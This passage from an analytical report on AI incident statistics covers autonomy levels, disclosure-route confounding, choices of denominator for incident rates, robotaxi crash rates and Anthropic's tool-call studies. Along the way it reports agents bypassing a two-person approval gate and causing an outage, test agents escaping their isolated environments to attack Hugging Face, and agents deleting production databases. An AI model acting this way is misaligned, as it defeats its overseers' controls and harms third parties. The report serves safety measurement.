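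- **Semi-autonomous.** The Replit agent ran several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a coding task that a user had given it.
- **Fully autonomous.** The Remoteli bot chose and published social-media posts in a continuous loop, with no person checking them.

The label depends on the authority the system exercised in the incident, not on the maker's claims about the product. A product sold as an autonomous engineer would not count as autonomous if it only suggested a bad command. In the three-way division, autonomous mode includes both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems.

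For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues take the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. In 81 of these, or 24%, a real party suffered a consequence, which they call realized harm. The other records describe demonstrations that harm was possible, or attempts and failures that hurt nobody. The share with realized harm rises with autonomy, from 8% in both the assistant and approval-gated groups to 24% in the semi-autonomous group and 54% in the fully autonomous one. This nearly sevenfold difference does not necessarily mean that danger increases by the same factor.

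That comparison leaves out purely advisory use, because even the assistants in the 336 records did something themselves, such as fetching a file. The full catalog has a separate group of 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of them (86%) involved realized harm, a larger share than for any autonomy label. People rarely publish reports about bad advice they ignored, so the advice in the catalog is mostly advice that hurt somebody, and the high share surely doesn't mean that advice is more dangerous than an agent with access to a database. The percentages reflect how events became public at least as much as how dangerous the systems were.

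### Disclosure route as a confounder

Kumar and colleagues also record this, by giving each event one of four disclosure routes: "in the wild" for an attack or attempted attack in real use, "safety failure" for an event that no adversary triggered, "responsible disclosure" for a vulnerability that someone reported, and "research demonstration". The table gives the number of records with realized harm in each group, out of all records in that group. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

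| Disclosure route | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Responsible disclosure | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All routes | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |
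| Records from the top two routes | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |

Records from the top two routes nearly always involve harm, and records from the other two almost never do. This is close to true by definition, since researchers usually report a flaw to get it fixed before it harms anyone. The last row nearly matches the row above it. Assistants have a low share of realized harm because 76 of their 83 records came from researchers. More than half of the fully autonomous records came from events in the field.

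The pattern mostly disappears within a single route. Among safety failures, the share with realized harm goes from 4 of 4 for assistants to 13 of 16 for fully autonomous systems, which is a decrease, if anything. Among events in the wild, it rises from 2 of 3 to 17 of 17, but three records are too few to rely on.

The research records also come from a few very active publishers. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 main records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Without them, the overall share of records with realized harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. The Agent Incident Registry warns on its website that "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked", but it also recommends the registry to regulators and insurers who want to know at which autonomy levels harm occurred. Those regulators and insurers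 could easily mistake the four percentages for levels of risk.

Kumar and colleagues therefore do not attribute the rise to autonomy. The registry does not record how many agents were in use at each autonomy level, and it has no matched pairs of systems that differ only in autonomy. As a check, they standardized the full catalog of 487 records to a common mix of disclosure routes. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, in the same order as before.

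Those adjusted figures are not directly comparable with the unadjusted 8%, 8%, 24% and 54%, because they come from the full catalog, which also includes 44 incidents with non-generative machines such as self-driving vehicles. Of those 44, 43 involved realized harm. But the counts in the table are enough to repeat the calculation for the 336 main records, using their own mix of routes as the standard.

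| Share of records with realized harm | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 main records, unadjusted | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| 336 main records, standardized | 23% | 28% | 22% | 32% |
| 487 records, standardized by Kumar and colleagues | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

Most of the rise disappears in both versions.

### Why the flat result doesn't settle the matter

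Concluding that autonomy makes no difference would be just as wrong, because parts of the standardized figures rest on very few records. The approval-gated group has only one record from the wild and one safety failure. Both involved realized harm, and standardization gives them enough weight to account for the entire 28%. If the record from the wild had been harmless, the figure would be 11%. About four of the 32 points for fully autonomous systems come from one research demonstration, in which attacker-controlled code ran on 16 people's machines without their consent. Kumar and colleagues say that cells this small don't support a precise adjustment.

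Using the catalog's mix of routes as the standard is also a problem, because that mix depends on who publishes and where the curators looked. It doesn't represent any real-world mix, and a different standard would give different figures.

A deeper objection is that the disclosure route may itself depend on autonomy. Imagine two coding agents with the same flaw, one that asks before it deletes files and one that doesn't. A user of the first agent refuses a strange deletion request and reports the flaw, and the event enters the registry as a responsible disclosure without harm. The second agent deletes somebody's files, and the event enters as a safety failure with harm. Deployment mode caused the whole difference, but an analyst who adjusts for the route would remove it as a quirk of reporting. Kumar and colleagues say that sorting by route is not a causal adjustment.

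The share of records with realized harm also can't show an effect of autonomy, because it is close to 100% in nearly every group. In the full catalog, 87 of the 92 safety failures involved realized harm, because few people report an agent's mistake when it hurt nobody. Even if autonomous agents caused ten times as many harmful failures per task as approval-gated ones, almost all the published failures in both groups would still be harmful.

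So the registry is compatible with deployment mode having a large effect or none. It does show that the unadjusted percentages, 8% and 54%, aren't evidence for either, though people are likely to quote them.

### What the registry leaves blank

The formula that divides harm by mode requires the size of each loss, but the registry records only whether a loss occurred. Kumar and colleagues had fields for bands of financial loss, whether the damage was reversible and how much authority the system had, but found too little information to use them. The field for which outside tools the agent could use is "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources contain no information on whether any safeguard worked. These facts would distinguish reckless model behaviour from a careless set-up, but the public sources evidently don't contain them.

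One curator made or settled the labels, and a second person then reviewed every record with those labels in view. This kind of review catches slips, but it can't measure how often two people would independently choose the same label, so Kumar and colleagues publish no agreement score. The lack of a score matters most at the border between approval-gated and semi-autonomous, where moving two or three records would change the results.

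Kumar and colleagues also declare a conflict of interest. Their employer sells security products for AI agents, so it has a reason to collect attacks and make agents look risky. But much of the paper explains that its most alarming percentages don't measure risk, which is some evidence that it isn't exaggerating the danger.

### When approval is only nominal

Some incidents are hard to place even with full information. One of Hoffmann's examples is the UK's cancellation of thousands of visas over an English test. The testing organization, ETS, used voice-recognition software to look for people who had sat the test for others. Formally, the software only advised, and two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should have raised doubts about the software, but the reviewers still declared more than half of the tests invalid.

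A reviewer who nearly always accepts the machine's answer gives little more protection than no reviewer. The ETS staff did use some judgement, though, since they classed the remaining tests only as questionable. In other cases the person has no real chance to intervene. US investigators of crashes with driver-assistance software found many in which the system handed control to the driver less than one second before impact. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models code some 1,400 AI incidents and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained. When an incident involved an agent and a stop would have been possible, the missing element was usually a technical means of stopping it.

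An agent can also bypass an approval gate. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems and took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Under the rule that Kumar and colleagues use, this would probably count as autonomous, because no one confirmed the action. An incident in which a reviewer clicked "yes" without reading would still count as approval-gated, because the confirmation step took place.

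Coding incidents by the authority the system exercised makes sense for describing a single event, but it distorts comparisons of rates. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks behind an approval gate and has 20 incidents, and in 15 of them the agent got around the gate. The real incident rate for gated use is 20 per 10,000. If the analyst moves the 15 to the autonomous group, the gated rate falls to 5 per 10,000, and the autonomous group gains 15 incidents from tasks that the logs count as gated. Approval gates would then look four times as safe as they are, because the gated rate would leave out the incidents in which the gate failed.

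The solution is to record two labels for each incident, the mode the deployer had set and the mode in effect when the harm happened. Rates should use the mode the deployer had set, because a company would count its tasks that way. The mode in effect helps explain the event, and differences between the two labels show how often gates fail. Neither label would reveal a reviewer who approves requests without reading them. To detect that, an analyst would need to know how many requests the reviewer approved that day and whether they ever refused one, which only company logs might record.

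### Breaches by agents under test

The most serious agent incidents of 2026 raise a different problem, because they happened before any customer was involved. In July, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents exploited a service reachable from their isolated environments, got onto the internet, and turned the service into a message board. About 1,200 agents were on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which stores and shares AI models and datasets. OpenAI described what happened as "dangerous actions that no human directed". *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites a post Anthropic published on 30 July about three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity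 evaluations.

OpenAI's agents were clearly autonomous, judging by the authority they exercised. But if an analyst puts the attack in the autonomous group and divides by the number of tasks customers ran, the rate for customers' agents rises even though none of those agents did anything different. The reduced safeguards distort the rate further, since customers would not normally use the models under those conditions.

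The existing schemes only partly cover such a case. The MIT tracker's "pre-deployment" label, for the period when only developers are using a system, would fit, but only 2% of incidents have it. CSET's annotators had separate fields for developers' tests in controlled and operational conditions, because controlled tests were considered less likely to expose outsiders to harm. The OpenAI test began in controlled conditions and ended on another company's servers, so the correct field changed during the event. Kumar and colleagues' "safety failure" is a reasonable fit for the disclosure route, since no outside attacker triggered the agents' actions. Under their counting rules, 700 agents in one campaign would make one record.

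The most defensible choice is to put systems under test in a separate group, outside the mix of customers' deployment modes. The breaches should still count toward total harm, because Hugging Face suffered an intrusion whatever the purpose of the run. They should also count as evidence about the models, because a model that breaks out of a test environment may do something similar in a customer's network. The group should be narrow. Amazon's engineers were using Amazon's own agent when it caused the outage in China, but they were doing ordinary maintenance on a live service, so that incident belongs with the deployments.

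## What should the number of incidents be divided by?

An incident rate needs a measure of exposure as its denominator. The invented example of Kitagawa's method used tasks, but a company could just as well count users, messages or tool calls. (A tool call is one request by a model to run a program, send a message or otherwise use an outside tool.) The choice can determine whether a new model looks safer or more dangerous than the one it replaced.

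### Tasks or tool calls

Suppose an older model needs 20 tool calls to finish a task and causes 4 incidents per 10,000 tasks, while a newer model needs 5 calls and causes 2 incidents per 10,000 tasks.

| Invented figures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tool calls | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Incidents | 4 | 2 |
| Incidents per 10,000 tasks | 4 | 2 |
| Incidents per 10,000 tool calls | 0.2 | 0.4 |

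The newer model has half as many incidents per task as the older one but twice as many per call. Both figures are correct because incidents per task equal calls per task multiplied by incidents per call, and the newer model makes a quarter as many calls per task.

A customer who wants the work done should prefer the newer model, which does the same work with half the incidents. The per-call rate helps someone decide where to put human checks. If a person reviews every call and is equally careful with both models, each review of the newer model's calls will prevent twice as many incidents.

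The per-call rate can also mislead. Perhaps 15 of the older model's 20 calls only looked up files, which could hardly hurt anyone, while all 5 of the newer model's calls changed something. Each model then made 50,000 calls that changed something, and the rate per 10,000 of those calls fell from 0.8 for the older model to 0.4 for the newer one. The older model looked safer per call because most of its calls were low-risk lookups.

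### Eight candidates

The table compares counts that could serve as the denominator of an incident rate for AI agents. Inflating the denominator lowers the rate without making anyone safer.

| Denominator | What it counts | What inflates it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People or accounts active in a period | Trial accounts, people who rarely log in | What share of a product's users does it harm in a year? |
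| Messages | Prompts that people send | Long, chatty conversations | How often does an answer lead to harm? |
| Tokens | Word fragments that a model reads and writes | Long reasoning, rereading the same files | How much harm comes with a given amount of computing? |
| Sessions | Stretches of use between opening and closing a tool | Automatic restarts, short time-outs | How often does a sitting end badly? |
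| Tasks | Jobs that someone hands over | Splitting one job into several | How risky is it to hand over a job? |
| Tool calls | Requests to outside programs | Retries, harmless lookups | How often does a single step go wrong? |
| Irreversible actions | Steps that nobody can undo, such as a payment | Needless deletions, a loose definition | When an agent does something final, how often does it cause harm? |
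| Running hours | Working time, added up over all agents | Waiting for slow programs, running idle copies | How much harm should a company expect from an hour of agent work? |

Users are probably the easiest to count, but their number is a poor measure of how much the system does. For example, Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report estimating that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI affects. The number of decisions could grow tenfold while the share of companies stayed at 99%. Similarly, if each customer goes from giving an agent one job a day to fifty, incidents per user can rise even if the agent has improved.

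Tokens and running hours have a similar problem to tool calls. An agent that does the same work in half the time, with the same number of incidents, has twice as many incidents per hour.

Exposure is meant to measure opportunity for harm, so several of these counts are unsuitable for any particular harm. Mengesha and colleagues propose asking every monitoring question in a fixed form: among a certain group that meets a certain condition, how many harmful events occur per period? Their question about chatbots and self-harm covers only conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so extra conversations about homework would not lower the rate. A similar question for coding agents might be: among tasks in which an agent can write to a company's live database, how many per year end with the loss of data that nobody asked the agent to delete?

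A comparison between deployment modes also needs a unit that exists in every mode. A chatbot in advisory mode may make no tool calls, so an incident rate per call is undefined for it. Tasks exist in all three modes, so they suit Kitagawa's decomposition.

### Three denominators for clinical AI

Santoro considers healthcare the hardest case. Hospitals already track adverse events, but he knows of no major regulator with a method for turning those counts into rates. He describes three possible denominators.

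The smallest unit to divide by is the model output, which includes every prediction, risk score or warning, even if no clinician sees it. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and current record systems can't trace a patient's injury back to a particular one. The next unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could count these decisions if their electronic records flagged them, but most records don't. The largest unit is the patient encounter in which an AI system was active at all. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but a visit in which the AI did something trivial counts as much as one in which it led to the diagnosis.

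Suppose a hospital has 20,000 such encounters in a year, with 200 outputs and 2 AI-assisted decisions in each, and 10 patients are harmed. That is 2.5 harms per million outputs, 2.5 per 10,000 decisions, or 5 per 10,000 encounters. If the hospital then installs a background tool that doubles the number of outputs, and nobody reads the new ones, the rate per output halves while the other two stay the same.

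According to Santoro, each denominator implies a different theory of who is responsible. He doesn't spell the theories out, but they are fairly easy to infer. A rate per output treats harm as a property of the model, so the developer is responsible. A rate per decision covers the moment when a clinician accepts or rejects the advice, so the clinician and the developer share responsibility. A rate per encounter covers everything that happened while the AI was in use, including staffing and training, so the hospital that chose to use it is responsible. A developer would naturally prefer the rate per output, which is by far the smallest of the three.

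Santoro points out that even a perfect count of AI-assisted decisions wouldn't show that AI caused the harm, since some of those patients would have come to harm anyway. Showing causation would take a controlled comparison with unassisted care. He would also split the denominator by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment, because one overall rate can hide a much higher one for some patients.

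### Crashes by level of automation

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automation. But according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Santoro is therefore too generous in calling driving the one AI domain where the denominator problem largely does not exist, on the grounds that regulators can see both crashes and miles.

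The order splits crashes by deployment mode into those involving automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving under set conditions, and those involving Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver must stay fully engaged. Both count as autonomous in the three-way division, but they differ in whether someone in the driver's seat is supposed to be supervising.

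Reported crash counts for automated-driving and Level 2 cars aren't comparable. Companies must report an automated-driving crash if it caused enough property damage, but a Level 2 crash only if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Most Level 2 cars are also privately owned, so the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints.

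Carmakers mostly don't publish how many miles their customers drive with assistance switched on, although NHTSA noted when it first released its crash data that manufacturers have this information. So outsiders can't calculate a reliable crash rate for Level 2 systems in general.

Sorting crashes within the automated group is difficult too. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that when a car has no driver, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered "Remote". An analyst who counts only "None" as driverless would find 456 driverless crashes for 2021–2024, 455 of them Waymo's.

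### Crashes per mile

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so its incident rate per mile can be calculated. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) published the most recent independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. They reduced 1,692 federal crash records to 977 distinct incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, with the automation off, or without a real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 159 as "yes" or "maybe", and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

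Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Newer figures on Waymo's website cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and compare only the more serious outcomes.

| Comparison | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Crashes a person would report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
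| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Crashes with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Teoh and colleagues also show why the denominator matters for a trend. Waymo's driverless crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its driverless miles rose from 9.1 million to 40.0 million, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. With only 16 crashes in the first year, that fall could easily be due to chance, but the near-tripling of the crash count is not evidence that the cars got worse.

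Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, and the records include a crash in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. If Teoh and colleagues had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, or 83% higher than the human rate. The favourable result therefore depends on their judgement that most of these crashes were too minor for people to report.

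That judgement is subjective, but only a large error would change the conclusion. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 of Waymo's 372 crashes, and 203 would have to count for Waymo to match the human rate. Jang had a language model apply a similar test, and it classed 26.8% of crashes as "yes" or "maybe", against 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61% below the human one.

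Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues left interstates and freeways out of the human crashes and miles. On the remaining roads, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Nobody publishes miles by speed limit, so they couldn't adjust for this difference.

Location matters just as much. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo multiplies the human rate by about 1.5 to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. This adjustment explains roughly the entire gap between the two human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, most of the gap must have another cause, and location is a likely one. Waymo weights the human rate towards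 the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use an area that includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco is about 76% lower than the human rate with the IIHS benchmark and 90% lower with Waymo's benchmark. Relative to the human rate, Waymo's rate is therefore more than twice as high with the IIHS benchmark (about 24%) as with Waymo's (10%).

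The average for human drivers includes drunk and distracted people, and many old cars. Comparing robotaxis with that average shows how they affect safety today, but not how they compare with a sober, attentive driver. The second comparison would require data on the miles people drive while sober and attentive, which nobody records. Insurance data can at least test the effect of car age. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Against the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Car age therefore explains very little of the difference, though Waymo took part in the study.

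Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Jang calculated that 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. Counting only driverless cars with people in them, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty miles, a bit like the older model's harmless file lookups, add to the denominator without exposing a passenger. Calculating injuries per passenger mile would require mileage split by whether anyone was on board, which Waymo doesn't publish.

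The numerator and the denominator must also count the same kind of thing. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi with one crash in 100 miles has the same rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. In the United States in 2022, the rate per million miles was 1.9 when counting crashes and 3.3 when counting vehicles in crashes.

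*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) may compare two different kinds of rate. It compares 1.67 autonomous-vehicle incidents per million miles with about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers, which looks like a rate per crash. It also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles from California only, and cautions that this makes the comparison unreliable. The raw incident count was almost flat and the rate per mile declined, but neither trend was statistically significant.

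The incident rate per agent also depends on how incidents are counted. If 700 agents join one attack, counting the attack as one incident gives a rate 700 times lower than counting each agent's part as a separate incident.

### When nobody publishes the miles

The IIHS study found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise's mileage wasn't available. Jang instead compared the types of crashes, which doesn't require mileage. A much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes involved a single vehicle or a turn across another car's path. This comparison doesn't show how often either kind of vehicle crashes, because a fleet could crash far more often and still have the same mix of crash types.

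For rear-end crashes, Jang used quasi-induced exposure, which takes its denominator from the crash data. The method assumes that how often a car is hit from behind depends on how much it is driven, not how well, so the number of times it is hit can stand in for miles. Driverless cars struck another car from behind 0.12 times for every time they were struck from behind, compared with 1.0 for human drivers.

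The method would overstate the safety of a car that brakes suddenly, because other drivers would hit it more often. Teoh and colleagues can check this for Waymo because they know how many miles its cars drove. Per mile, Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers and hit others 91% less often, so the method, if anything, understated Waymo's advantage. However, the 91% figure is based on only two crashes. Applying the method to software agents would require an event that happens to them in proportion to their use, however well they behave, and it isn't obvious what that could be.

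Mandatory reporting would be simpler. When NHTSA sought to extend its crash reporting by three years, IIHS (2026) asked it to require monthly mileage by location from every company. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it is currently impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash.

### Voluntary reports in aviation

US aviation has the opposite difficulty. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. They have good reason to, because the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize unintentional violations that people report promptly. The system has therefore collected a huge number of detailed accounts of how things go wrong.

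NASA warns against using its voluntary aviation safety reports to work out how common a problem is. People choose whether to report, so the reports aren't a random sample, and the number of reports about a problem is only a minimum for how often it happened. Dividing by flight hours, which are fairly well known, wouldn't fix this. If a safety campaign persuaded pilots to send in twice as many reports about runway near misses, near misses per flight hour would appear to double. Airline accidents do have a meaningful rate per flight hour, because operators must report them.

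The AI Incident Database is closer to NASA's system than to NHTSA's, since volunteers choose what to submit. Even if AI companies published perfect task counts, dividing the database's entries by them would give a rate of publicized incidents per task. That rate would still be useful for tracking trends if the share of incidents that reach the database stayed constant, which is a big assumption.

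### A unit for agents that act

Tasks are the best general denominator for agents. A job counts as one task whether an advisory chatbot, an approval-gated agent or an autonomous agent does it, and however many tool calls it takes. But tasks can get bigger. If agents move from fixing single bugs to rebuilding whole programs, incidents per task may rise even if the agents make fewer mistakes for the same amount of work. Analysts can partly correct for this by grouping tasks by how long they would take a person.

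For severe harm, the number of irreversible actions is a better denominator. An agent can make thousands of mistakes in a test copy of a program, and someone can usually undo them all. The mistakes that lose a company a day's business tend to be ones nobody can undo in time, as when the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database along with its backups. An agent that takes no irreversible actions has far fewer ways to cause such damage.

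But the rate per irreversible action can also hide an improvement. Suppose the older model in the earlier example took two such actions per task, one of them unnecessary, and the newer model took only the necessary one. The older model caused 4 incidents in 20,000 irreversible actions and the newer one caused 2 in 10,000. The rates are the same, although the newer model caused half as many incidents over the same number of tasks by skipping the unnecessary actions. An analyst should therefore also publish the number of irreversible actions per task, which can be multiplied by incidents per irreversible action to get incidents per task.

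Irreversible actions are also the hardest of the eight to count, because whether someone can undo an action depends on its circumstances. A deletion can be undone if a backup exists, but the log of the command looks the same either way. Even the people involved may not know at first whether they can undo an action, as with the Replit deletion, which turned out to be reversible.

Other cases are hard to classify. Nobody can unsend an email, but most emails do no harm, so counting them all would obscure the few that are harmful. A web request that leaks a password is as irreversible as a deletion, but it may look like an ordinary request in the log. One tool call can start a script that deletes ten thousand files, and an analyst would have to decide whether to count that as one action or ten thousand.

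A workable compromise is to fix a list of high-stakes actions in advance, such as payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to live systems, and count every tool call that performs one. The list would include many actions that someone could undo, so the rate would be too low. But if the list stays the same and the share of reversible actions doesn't change much, the trend would still be informative. Mengesha and colleagues make the same argument for estimating trends in harm when the absolute numbers are unreliable. The count would have to come from the logs of the developers and companies that run the agents.

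## Who knows how many actions AI agents take?

Several parties could count an agent's actions, and each would get a different number. Suppose a coding agent deletes a table from a company's database. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the model that writes the deletion command. The maker of the coding product receives the command and either runs it or asks a person first. The company using the agent loses the table. The database host receives an ordinary command from an account with the right password.

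The model provider has the widest view because thousands of customers build agents on its models, but it sees only what the model requested. It can't tell whether the user refused a deletion or whether the database was a test copy. Providers also can't see models that companies run on their own machines. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hundreds of models, acknowledges the same gap in its data.

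The product maker can see whether its software asked for confirmation and what the person answered. It still has to log the mode of each session, because one product can run in several. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents and their safety features, gives Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a range of autonomy levels. In planning mode it works much like a chatbot, and with automatic approval it takes many steps without asking. The mix of modes therefore can't be worked out from the number of Claude Code sessions alone.

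The company using an agent knows the most about consequences, such as what the lost table cost or whether a colleague later caught an error, and it can compare its agents' work with its employees'. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so much of it presumably goes unread. But Anthropic is an unusual employer, and most companies alone would have too few severe incidents to calculate a meaningful rate.

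The owner of a tool or website sees the action and may be the only one who knows whether a backup exists. The owner can't see what the user asked for or whether anyone approved the action, and may not know that the visitor was an agent. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Anthropic's web traffic carries labels such as "Claude-User", but the company publishes no fixed range of internet addresses for it. Any program can send the same label, so a website owner can count the visits but can't verify that they came from Anthropic.

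Adding these counts together would be a mistake, because the same deletion appears in all of them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its code, without using logs. That could help label products by deployment mode, but the code doesn't show how often people run the agent.

### Anthropic's study of tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the fullest published attempt to measure what agents do. The researchers defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. They randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude models.

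Claude then rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. For risk, 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from following explicit human instructions to operating independently. Claude had no fixed criteria for the steps in between, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7.

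The overall results were reassuring. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

These percentages don't correspond to deployment modes. An agent with restricted permissions has a safeguard even if it never asks anyone for approval, so the 80% mixes approval-gated and autonomous use. A person can also be "in the loop" without confirming each consequential step. And a chatbot that only gives advice makes no tool calls, so most advisory use is missing from the sample.

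The 73% could be wrong in either direction. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, it was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes identified a person where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But a customer might have an employee review an agent's work later, in software that Anthropic never sees, so some calls that looked autonomous may have had a human check.

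The classifier also couldn't tell tests from real use. In the group of calls with the highest average risk, 6.0, agents hid code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking software features. Anthropic suspects that many of these calls came from security evaluations. It also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. An analyst therefore couldn't use this sample to separate systems under test from customers' ordinary use.

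Sampling by call also gives long jobs more weight. An agent that makes 500 calls to edit files in one job counts a hundred times as much as one that books a restaurant in five, though each did one task for one person. This is partly why software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Anthropic can't correct for it because it has no reliable way of linking API requests into sessions. So the study can't count tasks, the unit that works best across modes.

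Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own product, Claude Code. It used 500,000 of them to study when people interrupt the agent, alongside data on how experience changes what they let it do. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Both samples come only from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly to write software. All of these studies cover only Anthropic's models.

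### What shares can show without a total

At 0.8%, the sample would contain about 8,000 irreversible calls. That number can't be the denominator for a rate of incidents across the API, because the study doesn't give the API's total number of calls. If Anthropic handled a billion calls a month, about 8 million would be irreversible, and if it handled 100 billion, about 800 million would be. Ten disasters a month would be a rate per irreversible call 100 times higher in the first case than in the second.

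Shares of calls can still show which mode is riskier at a given time, even if the total number of calls is unknown. Suppose an analyst knew of 200 incidents among the calls in Anthropic's traffic, 100 with a person in the loop and 100 without. Calls without a person made up 27% of the total, so each would have been about 2.7 times as likely to end in an incident as a call with one.

It doesn't cancel out of a comparison over time. Suppose that a year later, 40% of calls have nobody in the loop, and those calls lead to 300 incidents instead of 100. Whether they became more dangerous depends on how much the total number of calls grew:

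| Growth in all calls (invented) | Growth in calls with nobody in the loop | Change in their incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5-fold | Doubles |
| 2-fold | 3-fold | About the same |
| 5-fold | 7.4-fold | Falls by 60% |

An analyst who only wants the trend doesn't need the absolute number of calls, though. Knowing how fast it grew is enough.

### Automated and assisted use over time

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers a longer period. It classifies interactions as automation, in which the user largely hands over the task, or augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API was automated, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat website. In November 2025, the augmented share on Claude.ai rose 5 points to 52% and the automated share fell 4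 points to 45%, according to figures Anthropic published in January 2026. The trade news site PPC Land reported an augmented share of 53% for February 2026.

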